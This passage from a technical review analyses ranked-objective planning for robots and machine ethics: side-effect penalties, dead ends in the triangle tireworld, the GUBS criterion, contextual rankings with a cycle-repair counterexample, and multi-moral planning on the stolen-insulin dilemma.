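The reply describes the authors' intentions correctly but is hard to apply. The method exists because designers cannot foresee side effects, so they cannot know before deployment that all of them will be minor. The robot may not detect a serious one either, because after strict approval it records the same penalty for a splash and for a collision. Someone therefore has to review each side effect as it is discovered and remove the serious ones from the ranking, for example by forbidding the actions that cause them. The 2022 paper suggests a similar division when it says that redesigning the reward is better suited to safety-critical harm, which justifies taking the machine out of service.

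### Several robots, and choosing what to ask

The later paper *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to groups of agents. The agents learn together to reduce side effects while keeping any loss in task performance within an allowed slack. The reported results on two test problems were better than when the agents did not collaborate.

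*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses robots that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor computes the joint penalty and divides it among the robots. Each robot then plans again, giving priority to its own task and then minimizing its share of the penalty. That share depends on how much the robot could have reduced the penalty by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf. Suppose two robots cause a joint penalty of 10, the largest possible, and the first could have eliminated it while the second could not have reduced it at all. The formula assigns about 6.7 to the first but still assigns 3.3 to the second.

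*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses the weaknesses of individual kinds of feedback. The robot chooses both where to ask and what kind of feedback to ask for, based on how informative each kind has been, how much effort it requires and how likely the person is to respond. Some kinds include a severity rating, so a person who disapproves of an action can also say whether its effects are mild or severe. The robot then combines the task reward and the learned penalty in a sum with fixed weights. This removes the ranking and the slack that limited the loss of task performance. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), which cites the 2020 method, keeps a ranking but lets it depend on the context.

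## A car that may never arrive: ranking the chance of success first

The box-pushing robots can always finish their task, and the theorem of Miura and colleagues on ranked costs also assumes that some plan is certain to reach the goal. Many machines have no such plan, because a rover on Mars can get stuck and a robot in a building can fall down the stairs. The designer then has to estimate how likely the machine is to finish and decide how to rank that likelihood against cost and ethics.

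### The triangle tireworld

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) introduced the triangle tireworld, a standard test of such planning. A car crosses a triangular network of one-way roads. Each move may give it a flat tyre, and only some places have a spare. The direct road has no spares, while the longest route has one at every stop. A planner that ignores the odds and replans after each unexpected outcome tends to take the direct road, where the car cannot continue after a flat tyre.

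A small version has six places. The direct road runs from home through a junction to the destination. The outer road passes three garages, A, B and C, each with one spare. Side roads lead from garage A to the junction and from the junction to garage C. Suppose each move takes 10 minutes and causes a flat tyre with probability 0.5, and changing a tyre takes another 10 minutes. A flat on the last move does no harm because the car has arrived.

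| Route from home to the destination | Chance of arrival | Average minutes when the car arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.5 | 20 |
| Garage A, junction | 0.5 | 35 |
| Junction, garage C | 0.5 | 35 |
| Garage A, junction, garage C | 0.5 | 50 |
| Garages A, B and C | 1 | 55 |

The chance of arriving by the direct road falls quickly in larger triangles. With ten junctions in a row, the car would arrive about once in a thousand trips.

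### Why the expected cost is infinite

A car at the junction with a flat tyre is in a dead end, where it can no longer reach the destination and accumulates cost forever. Even a 1% chance of infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite, so a plan that succeeds 99% of the time has the same expected cost as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

This causes no problem while the outer road is open, because the planner chooses that route for its finite expected cost. If the road closes, every plan has an infinite expected cost and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

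One remedy is to assign a finite penalty to failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, while a much cheaper airline connection might not. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, so they should risk the connection.

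Charging the penalty on entry to a dead end can make a state look worse than a dead end even though the goal is still within reach. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a state has only one action, which costs 1.01 and leads to a dead end 99% of the time. The expected cost from that state is 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the machine give up in any state for the same penalty, which turns the problem into an ordinary shortest path problem.

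In the triangle, the direct road's average total is then 15 minutes of driving plus half the penalty for failure. If the penalty is below 30 minutes, the car stays at home. Between 30 and 80 it takes the direct road, and above 80 it takes the outer road. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which the planner always maximises the chance of success. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, though a penalty of 500 was high enough in all 21 of their test problems.

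### Chance first, then cost

For a climb of Mount Everest, Kolobov and colleagues consider any finite penalty for death wrong, because the climbers may regard their lives as priceless. They first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise the expected cost among the plans that achieve that maximum. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, use the same order and report solving such problems up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

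The plain flow constraints force the whole unit of flow into the goal, so they have to change. Let z(s) be the probability that the run ends in state s without reaching the goal. The two programs are

```
Stage 1   maximise     in(goal)
          subject to   out(s) + z(s) − in(s) = 1   start state
                       out(s) + z(s) − in(s) = 0   other non-goal states
                       x(s, a) ≥ 0,  z(s) ≥ 0

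Stage 2   minimise     Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a)
          subject to   the same constraints
                       in(goal) = P*
```

where P* is the best chance of arrival from stage 1. On the direct road, one unit of flow leaves home. Half of it reaches the junction with sound tyres and continues, and the other half reaches the junction with a flat and stops, so z is 0.5 there. The I-dual planner puts a penalty on flow that stops short of the goal, whereas stage 1 simply makes that flow as small as possible.

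These programs always have a feasible plan, because the car can stop at home with z(home) = 1. The solver therefore no longer reports an impossible task as infeasible, so a designer has to check whether P* is zero.

Kolobov and colleagues solve the two stages by value iteration. They first compute the best chance of success from every state, then delete the dead ends and every action that doesn't achieve that chance. Next they multiply the probability of each remaining transition by the chance of success after it and divide by the chance before it. This gives the probability of each transition among runs that succeed, and an ordinary shortest path method can then solve the second stage.

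If the first step starts by assuming that every state succeeds with probability 1, waiting at home wrongly appears certain to succeed, because it leads back to a state with that value. The algorithm has to find such loops and correct their values.

The two methods also calculate cost differently. Kolobov and colleagues average cost over successful runs only, which gives 20 minutes for the direct road. The linear program also includes failed runs, which end after 10 minutes, so its average is 15 minutes. Either average may work for driving time, but a moral cost needs to include every run. If a car injures someone and then breaks down, an average over successful runs omits the injury.

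### Above or below the chance of arrival

Suppose the road from garage A to garage B passes a school, and the developer adds a moral requirement that the car keep away from the school. The only route on which the car is certain to arrive now violates that requirement. The developer can rank the requirement above or below the chance of arrival, with driving time last in both cases.

| Order of priority | Route | Chance of arrival | Trips past the school |
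|---|---|---|---|
| School, chance, minutes | Junction | 0.5 | None |
| Chance, school, minutes | Garages A, B and C | 1 | All |

When the school constraint ranks first, the planner can always avoid violations, because a car that stays at home passes no school. The ranking therefore has the same effect as a ban. Four routes avoid the school, and the car takes the quickest because all four have the same chance of arrival.

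Ranking the chance of arrival second prevents one earlier failure. The discounted hospital robot could stay at the pharmacy even when an acceptable route was open, whereas this car sets off whenever an acceptable plan gives it any chance of arriving. That can be undesirable, since with ten junctions the car would set off on a trip that almost always strands its passenger. The developer could also count stranding a passenger as a moral violation, but then the car would never leave home, because staying there is the only plan with no risk of either violation.

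When the chance of arrival is ranked first, the moral layer makes no difference in this example, because it matters only when several plans are equally likely to succeed. If a second road had a spare at every stop and avoided the school, the car would take it however long it was. If one garage on that road ran out of spares on 1% of days, and the car could not find out beforehand, the gap would rule that road out. The car arrives at the garage with sound tyres half the time, so its chance of success would fall only to 99.5%, but it would go back to driving past the school on every trip.

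The two-stage repair required the car to arrive. Ranking the chance of success first extends that repair to tasks that no plan is certain to finish. Whether this ranking is acceptable depends on the task, as it did with the antibiotic and the towels. A developer who ranks the moral requirement first instead could set a minimum chance of arrival and have the car stay at home if the chance is lower.

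### A tiny gain at any cost

Suppose one plan succeeds 99.1% of the time at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds 99.0% of the time at a cost of 10. A planner that strictly ranks success above cost selects the first plan. Over a thousand trips, this choice adds nearly a million units of cost for, on average, one more arrival. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that such a ranking can accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success. When the objective ranked after success is moral, the extra cost is harm, and the ranking accepts any amount of it for the same small gain.

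The simplest solution is to add slack, so that stage 2 requires only in(goal) ≥ P* − δ. A slack of 0.1 percentage points is enough to allow the lower-cost plan. Slack also lets the moral layer affect the plan when it ranks second. If the car is allowed to give up 10 percentage points of its chance of arrival, it takes the direct road on 20% of trips and passes the school on the other 80%.

The designer gives up control over when the planner uses the slack. The planner would sacrifice the same 0.1 points to reduce the cost from 1,000 to 999. Too much slack also leads to cancelled trips. With a slack of 1 point, the planner switches to the lower-cost plan and has 0.9 points left. Stopping at home has zero cost, so the planner uses the remaining slack to cancel about one trip in 110 before departure. The designer can prevent this by allowing flow to stop only at true dead ends, but the planner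 may then choose a road where the car is likely to break down early.

Freire and Delgado replace the ranking with a utility for each run:

utility = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not.

Here C is the total cost of the run, u falls as the cost rises but stays between a lower and an upper limit, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the distance between the limits, every successful run is better than every failed one. But the planner maximises expected utility, so a large enough reduction in cost can still outweigh a small loss in the chance of success.

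The experiments use u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which lies between 0 and 1. If each successful run has exactly the stated cost and failed runs go on forever, the 99.0% plan gains about 0.364 from its lower cost and loses 0.001K from its lower chance of success. It therefore ranks higher if K is below about 364.

Freire and Delgado also prove a limit on how much chance of success the planner gives up. When u has a range of 1, the planner prefers a less reliable plan only if its chance of success is more than K/(K + 1) of the other plan's. With K = 99, the chosen plan always has at least 99% of the best possible chance. This guarantee holds for every problem, whereas for any fixed penalty for failure, they can construct a problem where the planner prefers the less reliable plan.

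Freire and Delgado tested the criterion on a simulated river with a waterfall at one end and a bridge at the other. Crossing by the bridge is certain to succeed and costs 201. Swimming is shorter, but the current may carry the swimmer over the waterfall. A strict ranking always picks the bridge. With K = 1, the utility criterion allowed some risk, and the chance of success stayed above 96% in all three currents they tried. In the strongest current, it gave a lower chance of success than a finite penalty for failure or a discount factor did at the same average cost. They attribute this to a risk-averse utility function, but a curve that falls steeply and then flattens favours gambles on cost.

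The designer gives up the guarantee that the plan has the highest possible probability of success. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019) confirms that the criterion implies neither this maximum nor the two-stage order. The best action also depends on the cost so far, so the planner must add that cost to the state. For the river's 500 cells and costs up to 1,000, this makes about half a million combinations. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, Crispino, Freire and Delgado instead use a method that samples possible futures.

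This dependence on past cost can bring back the original objection. Suppose K is 2, and a car can choose between a quick road with a cost of 10 and a 90% chance of arrival, and a slow road with a cost of 1,000 and a 95% chance. At the start of its trip, the car takes the quick road. If it reaches the same choice after accumulating a cost of 50, u is so close to its lower limit that further cost hardly matters, and the car takes the slow road. From then on, it would accept any further cost to raise its chance of arrival by about a third of a percentage point.

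## A mobile robot whose ranking of goals changes with context

The rankings described so far stay the same for a whole trip. A delivery robot may need several rankings, with speed first in an empty corridor and caution first among people. A designer can make the ranking depend on the robot's state, but a robot that switches between rankings may keep undoing its own progress and never finish its task.

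### A driver who gets tired

In their 2015 model, Wray and colleagues divide the states into groups and give each group its own ranking of goals. The car in their example can drive itself only where the speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour. A state records the previous and current intersections, whether the car is driving itself, and whether the driver is attentive or tired.

The car tries to minimize two quantities, time and fatigue. Time is the number of seconds spent on each road, plus 5 for traffic lights and turns. The fatigue measure is proportional to the time a tired driver spends at the wheel and is close to zero otherwise. Time comes first, with the 10-second slack, until the driver is tired, and then fatigue comes first. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each move, so after seven moves the driver is more likely to be tired than not. On a map of streets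 north of Boston Common, the plan uses direct roads for an attentive driver and longer roads that allow self-driving for a tired one.

The planner runs lexicographic value iteration on one group of states while holding the values of all other states fixed. It then moves to the next group, and repeats the rounds until the values settle. Wray and colleagues prove that the values settle if the group with the largest error settles first and then stays the same. Their driving model seems to meet this condition, because a driver can become tired but never recovers. The planner can therefore compute the values of the tired states without using those of the attentive states. The problem is harder when the robot can move back and forth between two groups.

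### Contexts, and an order among them

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extends this model to states that belong to more than one group. A context is a set of external features, such as being on a highway or in a construction zone, that determines how the robot should rank its objectives there. The designer supplies

- a list of contexts,
- an order of objectives for each context, and if necessary different rewards,
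- a map that assigns each state to one context,
- an order among the contexts themselves.

The last item determines which context applies where contexts overlap. For example, if a rough stretch of city road is both an urban area and a construction zone, the map assigns it to whichever context ranks higher.

The planner first computes one complete policy per context, treating the whole map as if it belonged to that context. It then joins the policies so that, in each state, the robot follows the policy for that state's context.

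### Two rooms and a robot that never arrives

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to an office. It can reach the office from a storeroom through a service passage, which takes 10 minutes and disturbs nobody, or from a lounge through a door, which takes 2 minutes but disturbs one person. Moving between the storeroom and the lounge takes 1 minute and disturbs nobody. The storeroom is empty, so the robot ranks saving time above avoiding disturbances there. The lounge has people in it, so the robot reverses that ranking there.

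| Policy | Action in the storeroom | Action in the lounge | Result from the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes first everywhere | Go to the lounge | Take the door | 3 minutes, 1 disturbance |
| Disturbances first everywhere | Take the passage | Go to the storeroom | 10 minutes, no disturbance |
| Joined | Go to the lounge | Go to the storeroom | Never arrives |

Both original policies deliver the parcel. The storeroom's policy sends the robot to the lounge to take the quick door, while the lounge's policy sends it back to take the quiet passage. Once the planner joins the policies, the robot takes neither route and moves between the two rooms forever.

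(As with the hospital robot that could wait forever, the example needs a discount factor above 0.9.)

### Finding and removing the cycle

In the contextual planner, a conflict is a state from which the joined policy has no chance of reaching the goal. To find conflicts, the planner assigns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then computes the value of every state under the joined policy. A state with a value of zero has no path to the goal. The printed pseudocode starts the goal's value at 0 and never updates it, so every state would count as a conflict. Starting it at 1 corrects this. A backward search from the goal would find the same conflicts. It would also avoid a problem mentioned in the paper, where the value of a state at the start of a very long trip can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

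A policy is conflict-free if the robot has some chance of reaching the goal from every state. In a model with finitely many states, this means that the robot arrives with probability 1. For example, if the robot has at least a 1% chance of arriving within the next 50 steps from any state, its chance of still travelling after 50,000 steps is at most 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. A conflict-free policy is therefore proper, although the robot may take a very long time to arrive.

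If the check finds conflicts, the planner removes them as follows:

1. It finds the lowest-ranked context that contains a conflict.
2. It fixes the robot's actions in all higher-ranked contexts.
3. It recomputes the policies of that context and any below it, from the highest to the lowest, and fixes each one's actions before moving on to the next.
4. It checks the joined policy again. If a conflict remains, it adds the next context up to the set and repeats from step 2.

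Suppose the lounge ranks above the storeroom in the two-room example. The planner keeps the lounge's action, which sends the robot to the storeroom, and recomputes the storeroom's policy. Going to the lounge would now only bring the robot back to the storeroom, so it takes the passage and delivers in 10 minutes without disturbing anyone.

### An order of contexts that defeats the repair

The paper assumes that a conflict-free policy exists and claims that the procedure always finds one in that case. The two rooms are a counterexample if the storeroom ranks above the lounge. The planner then keeps the storeroom's action, which sends the robot to the lounge, and recomputes the lounge's policy with disturbances ranked first. Taking the door disturbs one person, while going back to the storeroom disturbs nobody, even though the robot then never reaches its destination. The lounge's policy therefore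 sends the robot back. When the planner adds the storeroom to the set, it recomputes the storeroom's policy first, with every action in the lounge available, and gets the same policy as before. The procedure has now tried every context, and its last line returns the joined policy with the cycle still in it.

According to the proof, changes to lower-ranked contexts cannot cause conflicts in higher-ranked ones, because the planner has already fixed the actions in the higher-ranked contexts. But the robot may never reach its goal if those actions lead into a lower-ranked context where other actions send it back. The same failure occurs when a hospital robot minimises disturbances first and never leaves the pharmacy.

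The procedure would work if each recomputation had to return a policy that can reach the goal from every state. The highest context has such a policy by assumption. After the planner fixes that policy's actions in the highest context, such a policy also exists for the next context, because the planner can still follow the first policy everywhere else. The same argument applies to each later context, so the final joined policy, which is the policy for the last context, can also reach the goal from every state. In the two-room example, the robot would then have to use the door when in the lounge, and it would deliver in 3 minutes with one disturbance. Neither the counterexample nor this correction appears in the paper.

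The method of Wray and colleagues solves the two rooms under either ranking because it repeatedly recomputes each room using the latest values from the other. The storeroom's estimate for going through the lounge rises in each round until the passage becomes the better choice. They prove that their plan is a Nash equilibrium, which means roughly that no group of states can do better by changing only its own actions, but a plan in which the robot never arrives can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the passage is noisy and avoiding noise is the first objective in the storeroom. Moving between the rooms causes no noise and no disturbance, so changing the action in one room alone cannot improve the result on that room's first objective. The robot then goes back and forth forever under both methods, whichever room ranks higher.

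### Three simulated robots and a TurtleBot

The experiments use an underwater robot that collects chemical samples, a warehouse robot, and a taxi that can drive itself on some roads. The table lists each robot's contexts from highest rank to lowest.

| Robot | Context | Order of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater | Near coral with a sample on board | Coral, delivery, battery |
| Underwater | Elsewhere | Delivery, coral, battery |
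| Underwater | Eddy currents | Battery, delivery, coral |
| Warehouse | Slippery tiles | Slip damage, delivery, workers' convenience |
| Warehouse | Elsewhere | Delivery, slip damage, workers' convenience |
| Warehouse | Narrow corridors with workers | Workers' convenience, delivery, slip damage |
| Taxi | Roads that allow self-driving | Self-driving, time, comfort |
| Taxi | Elsewhere | Time, comfort, self-driving |
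| Taxi | Potholes with a passenger on board | Comfort, time, self-driving |

The paper compares the method with six others. Three ignore changes of context. One of these only tries to reach the goal, and the other two apply the highest context everywhere, one as a ranking and one as a weighted sum. The remaining three are an adaptation of Wray and colleagues' method that plans for the contexts in descending order, a neural network from earlier work that takes weights on the objectives as input, and the joined policy without the repair. The next table gives the percentages of conflicts and of trials in which the robot reached its goal, averaged over 100 trials in five instances of each problem.

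| Method | Underwater: conflicts | Underwater: arrived | Warehouse: conflicts | Warehouse: arrived | Taxi: conflicts | Taxi: arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted ranking | 40.4 | 39.2 | 34.2 | 28.3 | 13.1 | 88.7 |
| Neural network | 28.7 | 62.4 | 11.2 | 94.1 | 4.2 | 98.6 |
| Joined, no repair | 19.8 | 88.4 | 34.2 | 83 | 6.7 | 95.2 |
| Joined, with repair | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
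| With repair and learned contexts | 0 | 97.2 | 0 | 96.4 | 0 | 62.8 |

Cycles are common, and the repair removed all of them in these problems. This is good evidence that the repair often works, but the test problems may not contain the pattern that makes it fail.

The paper also compares the methods by their scores on their worst objectives, with each objective scored relative to its best achievable value. The repaired policy had the highest minimum score in all three domains, though some other methods did better on individual objectives. This measure favors balance, which makes it an odd test for a ranking, since a robot that follows a ranking should neglect lower objectives whenever they conflict with higher ones.

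In the physical test, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) collected and delivered an object in an indoor model of the warehouse. Over five trials, the repaired policy scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for avoiding the workers' corridors. The adapted ranking scored 0.72 and 0.94, and the neural network scored 0.43 and 0.83. Without the repair, the robot never reached its goal and scored 0 on both measures.

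### When the robot has to work out its context

In the last row of the results, the robot has no map from states to contexts and infers one from ten expert trips per problem. The planner computes each context's policy and compares it with what the expert did in each state. A context remains possible for a state if its policy matches the expert's action and its rewards match the observed ones. In a state that no expert visited, the planner can distinguish contexts only by their rewards. It breaks ties in favor of the highest-ranked context.

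With learned contexts, the taxi reached its goal in 62.8% of trials, fewer than with any other method in the table, and the results varied widely. A policy that passes the check in every state always arrives eventually, so the unsuccessful trials probably ended while the taxi was still on its way. The paper's explanation is that a policy can be free of conflicts and still have less than a 100% chance of arriving, but that cannot be right for a policy that passes the check in every state.

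Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, consider a group of robots that share one context for the whole task but do not know which it is. For example, underwater robots may have to form a ring around a crevice and measure the flow together to tell a coral zone from one with eddy currents. The robots visit landmarks like this crevice, starting with the one that would rule out the most contexts, until only one context remains. They then plan with that context's ranking of goals. Because the context never changes during the task, there are no policies to join and no cycles like those in the two-room case. But the robots travel to the landmarks before they know which ranking applies. In the experiments, they make these trips with a standard planner that only avoids collisions, so the robots could damage coral before they learn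 that they should protect it.

### Who decides the contexts and their order

The 2025 paper ends by acknowledging that defining contexts and assigning an order of objectives to each raises ethical questions, because ranking objectives often depends on the subjective judgement of domain experts. Its examples show how easily such judgements can be mistaken for technical settings. In the car example that introduces the method, avoiding uneven surfaces ranks above pedestrian safety in a construction zone. On a highway, travel time ranks first because highways are typically free of pedestrians, but the order would stay the same if someone were standing beside a broken-down car. Defining contexts by whether people are present, instead of by road type, would avoid this.

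The order among contexts is easier to overlook, because it looks like a rule for overlaps. In the warehouse, narrow corridors with workers rank last, so one that also has slippery tiles counts as a slippery area, where the workers' convenience comes third. The repair also changes the lowest-ranked context first, so the robot's behaviour changes first in the workers' corridor. In the two rooms, with the corrected repair, this order alone determines whether the robot disturbs someone.

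Designers could instead take the priorities from other people. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* proposes a method for inferring how someone ranks several objectives from their observed preferences. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), users tell the robot in ordinary language how to behave, and a language model turns their comments into rules for particular contexts. A second model identifies the context from camera images. The robot then converts the rules into weights between 0 and 1 on efficiency, speed, and distance from people and obstacles, so it has no strict ranking. Users can later revise the rules to correct a bad priority without understanding the planner, but the people in the lounge can influence the priorities only if the robot also takes instructions from them.

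## The stolen insulin problem: a planner with ranked moral theories

The people who must approve a machine may not agree on one moral theory, so the ethical part of a plan may need its own ranking of theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer include several moral theories and rank them or leave them tied.

The test case is an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. His neighbour Carla has insulin, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, Hal's regular delivery is two hours away, and he dies with probability 0.6 in each hour he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

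### Theories, considerations and ranks

The model, a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, is an MDP with a fixed number of steps. Instead of a reward it has

- moral considerations, which specify what to record at each step, how to combine the records when outcomes are uncertain, and which results are better,
- moral theories, each of which judges plans by one or more considerations (always one in the paper's examples),
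- a rank for each theory, where rank 0 has the highest priority and theories may share a rank.

The record for act utilitarianism is a number, here −10 for each death, which the planner averages over the possible outcomes. Stealing has an expected utility of −5, and waiting has −8.4. The record for an absolute ban on theft is true or false, and a plan breaks the ban if there is any chance it involves theft. The planner doesn't need a figure for how many thefts are as bad as a death.

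The self-driving car's moral principle passes or fails each plan separately, whereas these theories compare plans with each other.

### How one plan attacks another

The comparison uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines each possible outcome and asks whether the decision would still be defensible in hindsight. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of working and saving lives. If the research fails, the company can still defend its choice, because the gamble was worth taking. If it makes the beauty product, it has no good answer to the objection that it gave up a chance to save lives.

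Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this procedure into an algorithm for single actions, and the 2025 paper extends it to whole policies. Every possible outcome of a plan supplies an argument that the plan was right. Under a given theory, an outcome of plan A attacks an outcome of plan B if

1. the theory rates A's outcome as better,
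2. the theory also expected A to do better than B when the choice was made,
3. no higher-ranked theory expected B to do better than A.

The second condition protects a reasonable gamble that turns out badly, and the third applies the ranking of the theories. A plan's non-acceptability is the probability of its attacked outcomes, summed over the theories, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

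Suppose utilitarianism and the ban on theft are tied.

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Theory that objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | None |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 | Utilitarianism |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | Ban on theft |
| Steal | One dies | 0.30 | −10 | Ban on theft |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | Ban on theft |

Waiting scores 0.84 and stealing scores 1, so Hal waits. A third plan, which the paper leaves out of this comparison, is to wait an hour and steal if he is still alive. It scores 1.16, because the outcomes that are objectionable under utilitarianism have a total probability of 0.76 and those that are objectionable under the ban have a total of 0.40.

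The printed formula counts every attacking argument separately, which would give stealing a score of 3 because waiting has three histories (Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second, or survives both). The paper's diagram shows a score of 1, and its experimental results also fit a count of one objection per theory for each outcome.

### Only ties need the arguments

When utilitarianism is the only theory, the procedure chooses the same plans as maximising expected utility, although Kolker and colleagues present it as an alternative to that method, which they say can give disagreeable results. The second condition ensures that the plan with the highest expected utility faces no attacks, so it scores zero. Any plan with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best plan, so it scores more than zero.

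If there are several theories and none are tied, the planner follows a strict lexicographic order, as the race and rescue planners do when they have no slack. For theories that add up numbers, a series of linear programs could find the same plan if the state included the time step.

The arguments therefore affect the choice only when theories tie. A linear program is then not enough, because non-acceptability depends on which events happen together in the same run, while occupancy measures count each action separately. Non-acceptability also depends on what the other available plans could have achieved, but in a linear program a plan has the same value whatever the alternatives are.

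This planner can combine moral theories that have no common scale and explain its choices with arguments. It also returns the least objectionable plan when the self-driving car's program might find no acceptable one. However, it is slower than linear programming. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny. They also exclude plans that choose actions at random, because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision.

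### The search

The planner adapts AO\*, a search method that explores only the promising part of a problem. For each combination of state and time step, it keeps a list of the results that different plans could still achieve, with one entry per consideration. These begin as estimates supplied by the designer. The search then works as follows:

1. It starts from the initial state and adds the states that the current promising actions can reach.
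2. Working backwards from the latest time step, it recomputes each list from the lists of the possible next states.
3. It deletes any result that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every consideration and better on one. The ranking of theories plays no part yet.
4. It repeats these steps until there are no promising states left to explore and the lists stop changing.
5. It extracts the remaining plans, lists their possible histories and scores them by their non-acceptability.

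The third step can delete the plan with the lowest non-acceptability score. Suppose two plans are equally good for Hal, but one has a 50% chance of making Carla ill (utility −1) and the other has a 10% chance of killing her (utility −10). Her expected utilities are −0.5 and −1, so the search deletes the second plan. If the alternative is to wait, which leaves Carla unharmed but lets Hal die, the first plan has a non-acceptability of 0.5 and the second only 0.1. The first plan is the more sensible choice here, but the paper's definition of an acceptable plan requires the second.

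### What Hal does under each ranking

The experiments use a longer version of the case with 20 steps of 10 minutes. Hal dies with probability 0.6 at each step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught and forced to wait. While searching, he can leave a large sum of money, which covers the cost of the insulin with probability 0.7, or a small sum, which covers it with probability 0.1. Without her insulin, Carla dies with probability 0.1 at each step.

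One theory is based only on Hal's welfare and another only on Carla's. A third bans theft, and a fourth bans theft without compensation. The times are averages of five runs on a 2020 MacBook Air.

| Ranking | Plan | Non-acceptability | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla tied | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait at home | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
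| Hal, Carla and ban on theft tied | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal and compensation rule tied, Carla below | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

The model has only 286 combinations of state and time step. The search explored 243 of them, so it saved little work here.

The paper doesn't give the chances of survival, but they can be calculated from its model. If Hal waits, he will almost certainly die. Stealing the insulin saves him if he avoids being caught and survives two steps, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 12.8%. Carla then faces 18 steps without insulin and dies in 85% of these cases, so stealing kills her in 10.9% of all runs.

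This also explains the scores. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. Their second condition rules out that explanation, because no other plan gives Hal a better chance of surviving. The score matches the probability that Carla dies. Adding the ban on theft raises it by 0.128, the probability that Hal steals. Under the compensation rule, the increase is 0.038, because the large sum falls short in 30% of thefts. The resulting total of 0.147 still includes the objection on Carla's behalf, which ranking Hal above her should block. It is therefore probable that the label on that row is a misprint and that all three theories were tied.

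The ban on theft also has less influence than in the two-hour version. There, Hal always succeeds if he tries to steal, so every outcome of stealing violates the ban and the planner chooses waiting. In the longer version, Hal usually dies or is caught before he can steal, so the ban adds little to the score of stealing. An absolute rule therefore has less effect on the choice when an attempt to break it is likely to fail.

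The score measures how often an action is open to objection under a theory, but not how much is at stake. Suppose stealing gave Hal a 1% chance of survival and had a 10% chance of killing Carla, while waiting meant certain death for Hal. If Hal's and Carla's theories were ranked equally, stealing would score 0.10. Waiting would score 1, because whenever Hal died at home, there would be an objection under his theory that stealing might have saved him. The planner would therefore steal, although this raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.09. A planner using a single utilitarian theory that counts both lives would wait.

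### Adding a goal and a budget

The second model, a Multi-Moral Stochastic Shortest Path Problem, adds goal states, a positive cost for every step outside the goal, and a budget b for the expected cost. Kolker and colleagues interpret the budget as what the machine may spend on morality before it reaches its goal. They give the example of a system that invests a company's money and could go on donating to charity until the company was bankrupt. With a budget, it can donate for a while and then pursue its goal. The planner selects in three stages:

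```
Stage 1   keep        plans with expected cost ≤ b
Stage 2   minimise    non-acceptability among these plans
Stage 3   minimise    expected cost among the plans still tied
```

The budget is a fixed limit, and among policies that stay within it, ethics ranks above cost. Kolker and colleagues call a policy proper here if it has any chance of reaching the goal within the fixed number of steps, whereas in the race and rescue problems a proper policy reached the goal with probability 1. They assume that every policy with no chance of reaching the goal exceeds the budget, and that at least one policy with a chance stays within it. The model therefore guarantees only that the chance of reaching the goal is above zero.

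The budget b can strengthen this guarantee. If each step costs 1 and a run lasts at most H steps, a run that fails costs H, so the chance of reaching the goal is at least 1 − b/H. In the insulin case, where the goal is for Hal to have insulin, H is 20 and b is 18.5, so the chance is at least 7.5%. A smaller budget would raise this minimum but give the planner less freedom to act on ethical considerations.

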